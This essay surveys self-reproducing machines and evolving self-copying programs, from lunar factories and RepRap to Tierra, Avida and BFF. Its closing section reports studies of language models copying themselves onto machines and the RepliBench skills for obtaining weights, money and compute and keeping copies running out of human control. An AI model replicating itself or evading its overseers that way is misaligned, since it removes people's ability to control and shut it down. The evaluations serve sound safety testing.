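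One of their experiments comes close to reproduction. A tetrahedral robot with a walking stick reached down through a slot in a platform, lifted one corner of a flat arrangement of six bars, and held it up while the loose bars below shuffled into place to form a second tetrahedron. The final version produced three tetrahedra in ten attempts. Another robot shed a bar that had shut down as if its battery were empty and picked up a spare, a simple form of the repair that von Neumann's design lacked. But the robots made none of their own components, and people assembled each bar from more than $200 of bought parts.

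### Machines that would live off raw materials

In 1956, the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed machines he called artificial living plants. According to *From Idea to Reality*, they would take raw materials from air, water and soil, refine them with energy from sunlight, make parts and assemble copies of themselves. People would harvest the surplus. Moore thought a serious programme would take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, and several decades and hundreds of millions if it didn't.

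He expected the chemical engineering to be the hardest part. He also saw that the plants would have to be small or thin, because a machine's need for energy rises with its mass but the sunlight it catches rises only with its surface area. Doubling a machine's length, width and height multiplies its mass by eight but its surface area by only four. His economic test was that a population of plants should double faster than money does at compound interest. At 5% a year money doubles in about 14 years, so even a machine that reproduced slowly could pass this test.

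In 1957, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed a self-reproducing workshop whose machines could together make every machine in it, without any one machine having to copy itself. He wanted to find the simplest workshop from which a complete industrial plant could grow, and called this workshop the technical germ-cell. He also imagined workshops that built ever smaller copies of themselves until one was microscopic, after which engineers could plant factories like seeds. He acknowledged that different physical principles and manufacturing methods apply at different sizes, and left that problem to future research. He later worked on prototypes of some components but never completed a full design.

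In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon in much more detail. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a 100-tonne "seed" that lands, unpacks itself and grows outwards as a disc, initially 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight and cast it into slabs for the floor. Mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit round the factory and deliver the soil to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements with acid. Other sections would cast and machine parts and assemble them into new equipment, under a roof of solar cells. The seed would take a year to set up and would then produce 100 tonnes of its own components every year, enough for one copy.

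The 100-tonne mass and one-year copying time were trial values, not results. A seed of this mass, very roughly the payload of four Apollo missions, seemed possible to launch. The mass also lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tonnes for partly self-reproducing lunar factories and 433 tonnes for a seed sent to another star. A much smaller factory would have needed a new design, because some equipment does not shrink well. Each acid plant, for example, must weigh at least about a tonne, and the factory needs two. Freitas and Zachary call the design a proof of principle and its figures crude estimates.

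They estimate that a description of the whole factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory stick today. But nobody has written the description, and most of the engineering is working out what it should contain.

The study's most spectacular growth figures rest on a generous assumption. If every factory builds one copy a year by itself, then after a year of set-up and nine years of doubling there are 512 factories, with a combined output of about 51,000 tonnes a year. Freitas and Zachary also consider a "fast exponential" case in which all existing factories work together on each new one. The first copy takes a year, the second takes half a year because two factories share the work, the third takes a third of a year, and so on. The time to make *N* copies is then

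$$T = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}.$$

This formula gives an output of about a million tonnes a year after ten years, some twenty times as much as simple doubling. After 18 years it gives more than 4 billion tonnes, roughly the output of all human industry at the time, whereas simple doubling gives about 13 million. But the factories would have to cooperate perfectly. The ten-thousandth factory, for instance, would have to be built in under an hour, with ten thousand others contributing equally at a single site.

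### The price of the last few per cent

None of these growth rates will hold if the factory runs short of something it can't make. Freitas and Zachary report that earlier studies of space factories that were not meant to copy themselves estimated that 90–96% of the necessary material could come from space. Freitas and Zachary call the remainder "vitamin parts", because the factory needs them in small amounts and can't produce them.

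Suppose a 100-tonne machine makes one copy of itself each year, and so does every copy. After ten doublings there are 1,024 machines, of which 1,023 are copies. The mass of parts they must import depends on closure, which here means the share of each copy's mass that the machines produce from local materials. The last column of the table shows how many doublings are possible before the machines need more than 100 tonnes of parts a year from Earth, assuming that Earth can send no more than that and that parts are not stockpiled.

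| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports over ten doublings | Doublings with 100 tonnes of imports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes | 4 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes | 5 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes | 7 |

Even at 90% closure, each imported tonne yields 10 tonnes of new machinery, which could make the scheme well worth running. But the need for imports doubles every year with the machine population. If the supply of imports is fixed, growth stops being exponential and output settles at 10, 25 or 100 new machines a year, depending on the level of closure. Raising closure from 90% to 99% cuts the imports needed per machine tenfold but allows only three more doublings before output levels off. Exponential growth can continue only if imports grow too or closure reaches 100%.

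The parts a self-reproducing machine doesn't make tend to be the hardest to make, because of how engineers choose them. A space factory saves the most on launch costs by first producing heavy, simple things such as beams, floors and casings. That leaves parts that are light but hard to make, such as the microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments that Freitas and Zachary list. A plan for another space factory, published by the National Space Society, is similar. Only 4,900 of its roughly 150,000 tonnes of inputs come from Earth, mostly parts for power converters and for klystrons, which are tubes that amplify microwaves. The inputs from Earth also include 21 tonnes of dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon in solar cells and chips its electrical properties. The dopants make up about 0.01% of the total mass, but the factory can't make working semiconductors without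 them.

Rare elements cause a similar problem. For each element, Freitas and Zachary calculate how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to obtain what one kilogram of machine requires:

$$R = \frac{\text{share of the element in the machine}}{\text{share in the soil} \times \text{fraction recovered}}.$$

In a made-up example, iron makes up 30% of the machine and 10% of the soil, and the factory recovers 90% of it, so *R* is about 3. Copper makes up 1% of the machine but only 0.001% of the soil, and the factory recovers half of it, so *R* is 2,000. If the factory processes 200 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, it gets more than enough iron but only a tenth of the copper it needs. If it has enough of everything else, its closure is 99.1%. To reach 100%, it must either process ten times as much soil or do without most of the copper.

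*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that the NASA group aimed for 100% closure for materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily for information, since people on Earth might still direct the factory. In theory, the group's design reached full closure for materials by avoiding many scarce elements, and its list of necessary elements covered the chemicals for making chips. The chip plant alone would weigh 7 tonnes, 7% of the seed. A few kilograms of imported chips might therefore replace several tonnes of equipment, which is a strong reason for a real project to stop short of full closure.

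Making parts can also require more parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that full closure includes every tool needed to make the components, as well as the components themselves, and those tools have components too. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, half a new kind. The list grows by 500, then 250, and levels off at 2,000. If each kind requires 0.9 of a new one, the list levels off at 10,000. If each requires one or more, the list never stops growing and closure is impossible. Freitas and Zachary give this rule but no measured value for a real factory. They add that the factory must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

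### A printer that prints some of its own parts

RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath began in 2004, aims for less and has got much further in practice. Its machine is a 3D printer that melts a plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. Bowyer had noticed that very few organisms reproduce without help from other species. Clover, for example, relies on bees and provides them with nectar. He therefore designed a printer that would make parts for another printer and leave the assembly to people, who are much more dexterous. In return, the printer can make other useful things for them.

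The first printer built with parts printed by another RepRap made its first part at Bath on 29 May 2008. Jones and colleagues report that it worked as well as its parent. The design includes screws and other adjusters that let the owner correct a new machine, so small errors need not build up as they did in Kabamba and colleagues' simulated robot arm.

The share of itself that the printer makes depends heavily on what is counted. The first model, Darwin, printed 48% of its parts excluding nuts, bolts and washers, or 13% including them. The share by mass was probably lower still. The printed parts had a volume of 1,200 millilitres and would weigh about 1.5 kilograms if they were solid plastic of the kind the project favoured. They therefore made up at most 11% of the 14-kilogram machine, well short of the 90% in the lunar estimates. The motors, electronics, steel rods and belts were all bought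 from shops.

The next model, Mendel, included many improvements that users had suggested online. It weighed half as much as Darwin, cost €350 in materials instead of €500 and could print larger objects. The printed share of its parts, again not counting fasteners, fell slightly to 46%, but the printed share of its mass rose to perhaps 20%, mainly because the rest of the machine had become lighter. Users were the evaluator, and they cared more about a cheap, portable printer than about one that made more of itself.

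There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimate that there were about 2,500 machines by October 2009, more than nine doublings in under two years. But their estimate includes an unknown number of machines that could print RepRap parts but not a significant fraction of their own. It also relies on sales of electronics kits, which no RepRap could print. The growth is therefore only weak evidence that the printers were reproducing, though it does indicate that people wanted them.

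Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) looks back on the hope that 3D printers would print more printers until every home had one. The writer's club built one of the first RepRap Darwins in the United States from cut acrylic pieces that a visitor brought. Goudswaard (2017) concludes that such self-reproduction relies largely on the technology and resources that people can get locally. A RepRap can be copied in a town with a hardware shop and a postal service, but on the Moon it could only make plastic parts until its filament ran out.

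### Robots on the robot assembly line

Companies sometimes describe their factories as places where robots build robots. Freitas and Zachary report that the Japanese manufacturer Fujitsu Fanuc announced such a plant in 1980. The company expected the plant to make about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million worth within five years with 200. In March 2025 the American company Figure announced a plant where its humanoid robots would help assemble more humanoid robots. Both announcements were plans rather than tests of self-reproduction, and they concern how much human labour a factory can save. A factory could save nearly all of that labour while still buying every chip and bearing from suppliers.

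*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an experiment that automated the design as well. Lipson and the computer scientist Jordan Pollack had a computer evolve simple moving robots in simulation, keeping the designs that moved best, and then 3D-printed them. The robots worked much as predicted. But they could not design or print anything, so the computer and the printer had to make any offspring.

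Human industry as a whole makes all of its own machines, but it relies on people to run it and on the whole Earth for resources. Freitas and Zachary take this as proof that parts closure, the ability of a system to make all of its own parts, is possible in a large enough economy. An industrial economy is enormous, though, which would make it hard to send to the Moon, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient one could be.

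## What happened when self-copying programs were left to evolve?

A self-copying program needs no ore, motors or ball bearings, because the computer provides all its parts. Researchers can therefore start with working reproducers, let copying errors build up and watch for thousands of generations, as they have done since 1953. Taylor writes that most of these systems soon settle into a fairly stable state and then produce nothing of a new kind. Life on Earth has not settled in this way, and researchers disagree about why the programs do.

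### Numbers that need partners

Barricelli's reproducing numbers were the first of these systems. Each number copies itself a distance equal to its value, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. Mutations occur when copies of different numbers land on the same square. For example, if a 1 is two squares to the right of a 3, both copy themselves into the square just right of the 1, and the rule adds them to make a 4. The 4 then copies itself four squares to the right.

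Even with mutations, the numbers remain plain numbers. As Barricelli argued in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), single genes have the same limitation. Most come in only two or three variants, and selection can do no more than pick the best one. But a thousand genes with two variants each can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Barricelli therefore favoured symbiogenesis, the theory that genes were once independent, virus-like things that joined together. To test it, he changed the rule so that a number could multiply only with the help of a different number:

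1. A number *n* moves *n* squares and leaves nothing behind.
2. If the square it moves to held a different number *m*, a second *n* appears *m* squares from where the first one started. If that square also held a different number, the step repeats.
3. If two different numbers arrive in the same square, it stays empty. Two equal numbers merge into one.

A 1 by itself drifts to the right for ever and never multiplies. With a −1 beside it, this happens:

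| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 | −1 | | |
| Step 1 | | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Step 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In step 1, the 1 moves from C to D. Since D held −1, a second 1 appears one square to the left of C, in B. Meanwhile, the −1 moves from D to C. Since C held 1, a second −1 appears one square to the right of D, in E. There are now two pairs, and there will be three after the next step.

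Barricelli called self-copying groups like this symbioorganisms. The same pair turned up in an experiment where he filled the first row by tossing coins. A parasite also turned up, a group of numbers that fell apart alone but multiplied next to the pairs and gradually destroyed them.

Barricelli then moved to the computer at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, where he ran worlds of 512 squares for more than 5,000 generations and let some of the collisions produce new numbers. At first, one primitive group would take over a world within a few hundred generations. Later runs produced a succession of dominant species. Some groups exchanged segments in a way that resembled sexual reproduction. Damaged groups could also repair one another. In one test he deleted many of the numbers in about five neighbouring groups. None could have recovered alone, but together they restored the original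 pattern within a few generations. He also set successful species against each other and concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

Barricelli's first account of the 1953 runs appeared in Italian in 1954. Giulia Bianchi and Tim Taylor have translated it as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (Barricelli, 2026), and Taylor has rewritten the simulation in C++, according to his website's *News archive* (2026).

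In 1959 and 1960, Barricelli tried to make the organisms do more than reproduce. When two competed for a square, they played Tac Tix, a game in which players take turns removing counters from a board, and the winner took the square. A fixed rule translated sixteen of an organism's numbers into a strategy. *From Idea to Reality* reports that in several runs a growing share of the organisms played with some skill, though results varied and a parasite disrupted the improvement in at least one run.

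The game gave evolution a task but also limited how far it could go. Tac Tix is finite and involves no luck, so a perfect strategy exists and no player can improve on it. The organisms were probably still far from that limit, since Barricelli was measuring progress by the share of them that played with any skill at all. *From Idea to Reality* also reports the critic Alexander Galloway's broader objection that the game could not evolve along with its players. They could improve at Tac Tix, but they could not start a new contest or change how their numbers became moves.

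### Tierra and its parasites

The ecologist Thomas Ray began with a more capable ancestor, an 80-instruction program he wrote by hand. His system Tierra, which he described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), is a simulated computer that runs hundreds of small programs at once. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, reserves a block of memory of the same length, copies its instructions into that block one at a time and starts the copy running as a separate program.

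In Tierra, programs compete for memory and processor time without being scored, and those that leave more offspring become more common. Programs vary because memory changes at random and instructions occasionally go wrong, for example by miscopying. When memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes mostly the oldest programs, but it gets to a program sooner if that program causes errors.

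Programs in Tierra can read and run one another's code but cannot overwrite it. Taylor considers this protection critical because it allowed evolution to continue for a long time. Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs compete to crash each other in shared memory, has no such protection. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues built a similar system, Coreworld, in which programs evolve. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple two-instruction copiers often took over Coreworld, while a more complex copier that the experimenters put in died out because of its own copying errors.

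Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. One had only 45 instructions and no copying procedure. Tierra's programs jump to the nearest code that matches a given pattern, rather than to a numbered address, and that code may lie in another program. When the parasite searched for a copying procedure, it found its neighbour's, which then copied the parasite. Reproducing this way took little computation, but it required hosts nearby. Some hosts became resistant, and hyper-parasites evolved that captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

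Genomes also shrank. If every program gets the same processor time regardless of length, shorter ones can make more copies of themselves. Evolution eventually produced a complete self-copier of 22 instructions, just over a quarter of the ancestor's length. Other programs became faster by copying three instructions on each pass through the loop instead of one, a technique human programmers also use.

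These were real improvements that Ray had not written in. But a program can only shrink so far, and the new forms mostly solved the same problem more efficiently. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution* (2001), describes Tierra's innovations as "more-of-the-same". He reserves "fundamentally new" for changes such as the first use of light or sound, the ability to fly, or the joining of single cells into a larger body. Tierra's programs had nothing to sense except memory. Ray had hoped for an equivalent of many-celled organisms, but he had not built the system around any theory of how they arise. Taylor also thinks the parasites were less surprising than they seemed, because Tierra's design and the way Ray wrote the ancestor made them very easy for evolution to find. For instance, Tierra's jumps work by pattern matching, so a program that loses its copying procedure automatically searches for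 another program's.

### Avida and the value of simpler steps

Avida, which Chris Adami and Titus Brown introduced in 1994, gives each program private memory and a place on a grid. It also adds an evaluator that gives extra processor time to programs that carry out certain calculations, so they can reproduce faster.

Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003) to find out how evolution could produce a complex ability. The target was EQU, a function that compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. For example, it produces 1001 from 1100 and 1010. The only logical operation available to the programs was NAND, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, connected in the right way, plus instructions to move the numbers around.

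Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine functions, from simple ones that doubled a program's speed to EQU, which multiplied it by 32. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. They rewarded only EQU in another 50 populations, and it evolved in none of them. The true rate without the other rewards could be as high as about 6%, which is far below the 46% seen with them.

The first programs that could perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they differed from the original ancestor by many, and EQU depended on a large number of these. Different populations reached EQU by different routes, so no particular simpler function was essential. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful when they first occurred. The experiment is strong evidence that mutation and selection can build a complex function from simpler ones if the simpler ones are also useful.

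But the nine functions were useful to the programs only because Lenski and colleagues chose to reward them and set the size of each reward. Once a program could perform all nine, it could gain only by performing them faster or with fewer instructions. In a forest, by contrast, each new species can be food, shelter or a threat for others, so new abilities can become useful without anyone choosing to reward them.

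### Copiers that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written copier. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked whether copying could arise from random code. They used a small programming language, BFF, in which a program can rewrite itself by copying bytes from one place to another. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The value 0 is used to end loops, and the rest do nothing.

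The experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. In every round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one 128-byte program and cuts it in half again. Nothing rewards copying, but a program that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself turns one copier into two.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. One of these programs was a short loop that wrote out its own code in reverse. The copy still matched the original because the code was a palindrome.

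Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another. Luck in the starting soup did not seem to explain the takeovers. When a soup was seeded with a working copier, copiers took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs, but unseeded soups had a takeover in only 3 of 1,000 runs of that length. Random mutation wasn't necessary either, since copiers took over in about half of the runs with no mutations and a fixed pattern of pairings.

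Two of the same researchers have since helped to weaken that conclusion. The 2024 study could detect copiers only once they had spread through the soup, and many die before that. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested individual programs directly. Their detector runs a program with random partners for several generations and checks how many of its bytes survive in the same places. This let them compare the soup with simply generating random programs:

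| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average, to find a copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 also made common | 94,000 |

The soup was about six times as fast as plain random sampling, but random sampling with a better mix of bytes needed far fewer programs than the soup. In the 2024 version of the language, a random 64-byte program contains only two or three instructions on average, so most programs do almost nothing. If half the bytes are instructions, a program contains about 32 instructions. The byte value 64 helps because it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, which makes an aligned copy easier to produce.

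Generating a whole new program changes more bytes than one interaction in the soup does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried small mutations. With the best mix of bytes and only one byte in 200 changing per round, they found a copier after about 1.9 million programs, still sooner than in the soup. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had earlier found self-copying Lisp programs by random search.

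A copier still needs interaction to spread, since programs that never meet cannot overwrite each other. Knierim and colleagues also blocked the soup from building long strings out of many smaller copied pieces. Copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over. The soup is therefore good evidence that copying can arise without anyone writing a copier, but not that interaction between programs is an especially good way to discover one. The best mix of bytes also came from people who already knew what a copier needs.

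The choice of language matters at least as much. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copying programs took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest copier Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant with a 25-byte copier, but no copiers arose in either version, even after billions of executions. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, a random program would match them about once in 10⁶⁰ tries.

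After a takeover, the soup kept changing for a while. In one BFF run that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced, the first copiers gave way to spreading zeros, and then a new family of copiers took over. They saw more change in simulations of the Z80, a real processor chip. The early copiers used a feature of the chip's temporary storage to write into their neighbours, and several varieties coexisted. Later copiers used instructions that copy a whole block of memory, and these took over the grid. But what changed was how the programs copied. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that more complex behaviour might follow, but they leave open how much.

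### A language model that writes the mutations

Random mutation usually breaks a program, but a language model trained on a great deal of code can propose changes that are more likely to work. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs, called warriors, for the game Core War. Warriors compete in a circular memory, typically of 8,000 instructions, and the last one still running wins. Common tactics are planting instructions that crash opponents, searching for opponents and making many copies of themselves.

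The method begins with one warrior. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and modifies old ones, and a simulator makes them fight. To prevent the search from settling too early on one type, the harness groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group. Each round's champion joins the next round's opponents, so later champions must beat a growing list of earlier ones.

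A warrior that the language model wrote in a single attempt, without evolution, beat only 1.7% of human-written warriors on average. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human ones. Together, the evolved warriors defeated 89.1% of the human set, and defeated or drew with 96.3%. But each was a specialist, and on average each defeated or drew with only 27.9%.

The warriors became more general as they evolved over several rounds against a growing list of opponents. Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, they did better on average against human-written warriors they had not met during evolution. One evolved warrior beat about 80% of these. Evolving against the full list also led to 77% fewer cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, than evolving against only the latest champion.

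Warriors from separate runs also became more similar in their results against the human opponents, though their code remained varied. Their behaviour changed less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this slowdown, because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition, falling from half of a list of two to a tenth of a list of ten. They had not expected runs with different starting points to converge, though they stress that the tendency is weak and shows up only across many runs.

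An arms race can therefore produce better players without producing new strategies indefinitely. This one is also less independent than Tierra, because although some warriors copy themselves during a battle, the harness selects which ones have descendants and the language model writes those descendants. Neither the model nor the rules of the game change. Larger models made no significant difference in preliminary tests, so a better source of mutations might not be enough to keep new strategies appearing in this setup.

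### Measuring whether novelty continues

Claims about plateaus need some way to tell a stream of real innovations from random change. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed evolutionary activity statistics for this purpose in the early 1990s. The idea is that a useful variant should persist and spread. If $n_i(s)$ is the number of copies of variant *i* at time *s*, its activity up to time *t* is

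$$A_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} n_i(s).$$

For example, a variant that has 30 copies for 20 steps has an activity of 600. On a plot of activity over time, each successful variant produces a rising wave that levels off when the variant dies out.

Some variants persist by luck, so the method also runs a "shadow" population. It has the same births, deaths and mutations, but chance decides which individuals reproduce or die. If the luckiest variant in the shadow reaches an activity of 400, a variant in the real population counts as adaptive only when it passes 400. Researchers then track three quantities:

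- Diversity: how many variants exist at a given time.
- Mean activity: the total activity of the existing variants divided by their number.
- New activity: how often variants pass the threshold for the first time.

In 1998 Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder used these measures to sort evolving systems into three classes, according to whether their adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded. A system in the unbounded class must keep producing new adaptive variants while its diversity or mean activity continues to grow. They placed the fossil record in this class, but not Echo, John Holland's simulated ecology.

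The results depend on what counts as a variant, which could be every distinct program, every species or every useful piece of code. The same run may look busy at one level and static at another. Persistence also does not distinguish a new kind of organism from a slightly shorter copier. Taylor accepts that in some systems of this type new successful individuals keep appearing and activity does not die away, but he objects that the new individuals are the same sort of thing as before.

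Alastair Channon reported that Geb, a world of simulated creatures controlled by evolving neural networks, met the standard for unbounded activity. Taylor cited that work in 2015 but still judged that no artificial system had produced novelty so interesting that a researcher would refuse to switch it off. Taylor's standard is demanding, but it depends on the researcher's opinion. The activity statistics avoid that subjectivity, though they may measure the wrong thing.

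A single run may also be unrepresentative. In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam ran the same evolving system 19 times, changing only the seed of its random number generator. They compared the runs on twelve measures and plotted their activity waves. Few claims about whether such systems plateau are based on that many runs.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used a different measure, high-order entropy, to detect takeovers. It compares how varied the individual bytes are with how far a compression program can shrink the whole soup. Random bytes are varied but can't be compressed, so they score about zero. A soup full of copies of one program also has varied bytes, but it compresses very well, so it scores high. The measure is useful for detecting when a copier appears, but it can't measure open-endedness, because a soup frozen into identical copies would keep its high score forever.

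### Taylor's five requirements

Taylor asks what a world must contain for novelty to continue, rather than how to measure novelty. He lists five requirements he considers necessary and, more tentatively, sufficient. He discusses Tierra and Avida under several of them but does not grade either system, so the verdicts in the table are partly inferred from how the systems work.

| Requirement | Tierra | Avida |
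|---|---|---|
| Individuals that survive long enough to reproduce reliably | Yes, through memory protection | Yes, through private memory |
| A world that allows practically unlimited kinds of individuals and interactions | Many programs, few interactions | Many programs, very few interactions |
| Parents that can have more complex offspring | Yes, but the interpreter is fixed | Yes, but the interpreter is fixed |
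| Mutations that often lead to other viable individuals | Yes, mostly to similar copiers | Yes, where simpler functions earn rewards |
| A continuing pressure to change | For a time, through parasites | Mostly until the rewards run out |

Both systems meet the requirement for reliable reproduction, but only because their designers protected the programs from each other, whereas living things have to maintain themselves against decay and attack. Taylor points out that this protection also leaves the programs rather isolated, with fewer ways to affect each other.

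Tierra and Avida both allow an enormous number of possible programs, but those programs can do only a few kinds of things. Avida's programs can calculate, and Tierra's can copy code and use other programs' code. Taylor regards the evolution of new senses and new ways of acting as among the most remarkable events in the history of life, but neither system has light, heat or chemistry for a program to detect.

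More complex offspring are possible because the program in both systems is both run and copied, like the description in von Neumann's design. But the processor that interprets the program is part of the simulated world and cannot mutate. Taylor would also like other parts of the process to evolve, such as mutation rates and the way parents pass on information. He mentions a second, much less explored route to complexity, in which two or more individuals combine, as Barricelli's numbers did.

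Lenski and colleagues' experiment bears most directly on mutational pathways. All 100 populations had the same instruction set, so EQU was possible in each, but it evolved only where simpler functions were rewarded. Whether a pathway exists therefore depends on the environment as well as the genetic language. Tierra had plenty of pathways in one direction, towards shorter and faster copiers.

Continuing pressure to evolve must come from a changing environment, and in nature other organisms cause much of that change. Tierra had some of this pressure while hosts and parasites evolved against each other. In Avida's standard set-up, programs compete for space on the grid, but the value of each function stays the same whatever neighbouring programs do.

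Taylor's list of five requirements is useful for finding what a system lacks, but the claim that they are sufficient would be hard to refute. If a system reached a plateau, a defender could always say that its world was not rich enough. The claim will be testable only if someone can state in advance how much of each requirement is enough.

### Why did the systems stop producing new kinds?

One explanation is that the experiments were too small. Barricelli's worlds had 512 squares. Ray's memory typically held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 copies of the ancestor. The Earth has an estimated 10³⁰ bacterial cells, and evolution has had billions of years. Experiments this small can't rule out that something new would have appeared with vastly more computation.

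Researchers generally report an early burst of novelty followed by variations on the same forms. If computation were the main limit, they would expect novelty to still be arriving slowly when the run ended. More computation would give Tierra more chances to find a copier of 21 instructions, but it would not give the programs anything new to do. The same amount of computation also achieves much more in a well-chosen world. Knierim and colleagues reduced the number of random programs needed to find a copier by a factor of about 300, just by changing how common each byte was. That result concerns the first appearance of copying, not what happens later, but it shows how easily poor design can look like a shortage of computing power.

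Another explanation is that the genetic language is too rigid. In SUBLEQ, the language clearly prevented evolution from starting at all. In Tierra, the fixed interpreter limits what can change. But a fixed interpreter can't be the whole explanation, because life has diversified enormously with an almost fixed genetic code. What the code produces matters more. The genetic code specifies proteins, which can capture light, digest wood or contract muscles, while Tierra's instructions can only move numbers around in memory. The Core War experiments also count somewhat against this explanation, because the runs still converged even though a language model can make much more sensible changes than random mutation. The fixed game may have caused that convergence, however.

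The evidence best supports the third explanation, that the worlds were too poor, and in particular that organisms had too few ways to affect one another. Taylor himself attributes much of the problem to this. The best controlled test comes from Avida, where changing only the environment raised the number of populations with EQU from none to 23 out of 50. Tierra's most interesting period also came from an interaction between programs, when parasites changed what a host needed to succeed.

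Evolution goes further when people reward nine functions instead of one, and it might go further still with 900, but any list people write is finite. For evolution to continue without people adding to the list, the organisms would have to keep creating new opportunities and dangers for each other, as plants did when they provided food and shade for animals.

Barricelli came to a similar view. In his last paper on the subject, in 1987, he proposed dropping the predefined game and letting his organisms evolve structures, such as membranes, that would let them control their surroundings under the ordinary laws of their world. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he was 75 and wrote the paper as suggestions for a future programmer.

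## Can a language model reproduce itself, and can its descendants adapt?

Language models can write code and operate computers, so a model might be able to set up a copy of itself without a person doing the work. Its success would depend on its skills and on what it has access to. A model that is very good at copying itself may still have descendants that never change, so the ability to self-copy doesn't show that a line of copies could evolve.

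A model's weights are stored in a file, and computers copy files exactly, so a copy of a model with 70 billion parameters has the same 70 billion numbers. If somebody altered one of those numbers, all later copies of the altered model would inherit the change. But copying alone doesn't produce any changes, so natural selection has no differences to act on, however many copies there are. Malware has also copied itself between machines for decades, as the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly points out in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Making a better worm, though, has generally required a programmer.

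A model could still change its harness by rewriting its prompts or tools before starting a copy, which would then inherit the new version. But the main tests of copying have measured whether a copy runs, not whether it is better than its parent.

### Starting a copy on a prepared machine

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. A trial succeeded if the system started a separate copy that had the same functions and kept running. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. With so few trials, the gap could easily be due to chance.

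Pan and colleagues gave the system a lot of help. They told it to replicate itself, started it in the folder that held its own weights and code, and gave it a machine that could run two full models at once. Their harness let the model type commands and, at each step, prompted it to explain the situation, identify what was missing and plan three steps ahead. But nobody intervened during the trials, some of which took more than 30 steps.

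They chose open models because a system that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot copy the model's weights. It could copy its harness, but the copy would still depend on the company's server.

The failures were quite basic. In three trials, Llama produced no workable plan. In one of these, its plan did not account for the copy needing a running model of its own. In another failed trial, the system shut down the process running its own model because it had identified that process as a possible obstacle.

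Pan and colleagues also told the systems to pass the instruction on, so that the copy would make another copy. Both models did this at least once. That meets the basic definition of self-reproduction, but the title's claim that these systems have crossed a "red line" is too strong because, like Zykov's tower of cubes, they assembled a copy from finished parts that people had supplied.

### Tests of the separate skills

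Outside a laboratory, a model would have to find a computer for its copy and keep the copy running there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published a benchmark for the necessary skills in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* covers four domains:

- obtaining the model's own weights
- getting a copy to run on new computers
- obtaining money or computing power
- keeping the copy running, and out of human control, for long periods.

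*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues) has 86 tasks in 20 families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. Each score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts will score just over 50%.

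Models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a computer of the right size from a cloud provider. They failed completely at the kind of identity checks that financial services require of new customers, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI expected later models to do substantially better on the identity checks because image generation was improving.

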